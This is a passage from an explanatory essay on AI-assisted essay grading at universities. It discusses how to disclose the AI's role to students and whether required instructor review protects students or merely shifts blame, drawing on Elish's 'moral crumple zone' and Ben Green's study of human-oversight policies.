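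Disclosure is useful when students learn before they submit their work what the AI will do, and learn with the grade whether a person read that work. "AI helped to grade this essay" could describe anything from counting spelling errors to deciding the whole mark. "An instructor reviewed this grade" would be misleading if the instructor approved it in three seconds, even if the log shows the instructor's name. It would be more honest to say, "An AI proposed this score. An instructor approved it without reading your essay. You can ask for a person to mark it."

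Few universities would want to send that message, which is a good reason to draft it before choosing a workflow. However, students who are told that an AI marks their work may tailor their writing to it, for example by adopting the bland or flowery style that Williamson mentions. Universities can limit this by explaining the AI's role and the rubric without publishing the full prompt.

### Whether required review protects students or shifts blame

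Accuracy is not the only reason to require human review. An instructor may know that a student was ill, or that the class spent a week on an argument the AI treats as irrelevant. They can also explain a mark face to face and revise it after a complaint. People also notice absurd results that automatic checks miss, as the teacher in Massachusetts did.

Critics reply that a person who cannot realistically catch the errors gives the appearance of control and takes the blame when the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. The instructor's name is on all 200 grades, so a university could blame the instructor's carelessness for errors caused by its software.

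Required review can also make a poor system easier to adopt. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. The policies lend legitimacy to algorithms that officials might otherwise have rejected. Green proposed requiring an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm.

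The objection is strong against a rule that asks only for human approval, but weaker where instructors have time to read and a real chance of noticing the error. Removing the instructor would not solve the problem, because the wrong scores would then reach students with even less chance of correction. Green's proposal suggests a better rule, under which the university has to prove that its reviewers can do the job. It could publish how many planted errors its instructors catch in the time they have. If they caught only one in ten, the university could hardly blame an instructor for missing a real error.

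Under the rule, the university would also have to decide whether to extend the two-hour budget. It could pay for the other 15 hours of reading, and for a regulated qualification in England it would probably have to pay for at least some of them. Where the law allows, it could instead tell 176 students that the AI graded their essays, audit a sample of those grades and offer a human mark to anyone who asks. The instructor would then be responsible for the grades on the 24 essays they had read, and the university for its decision to leave the rest to the AI.
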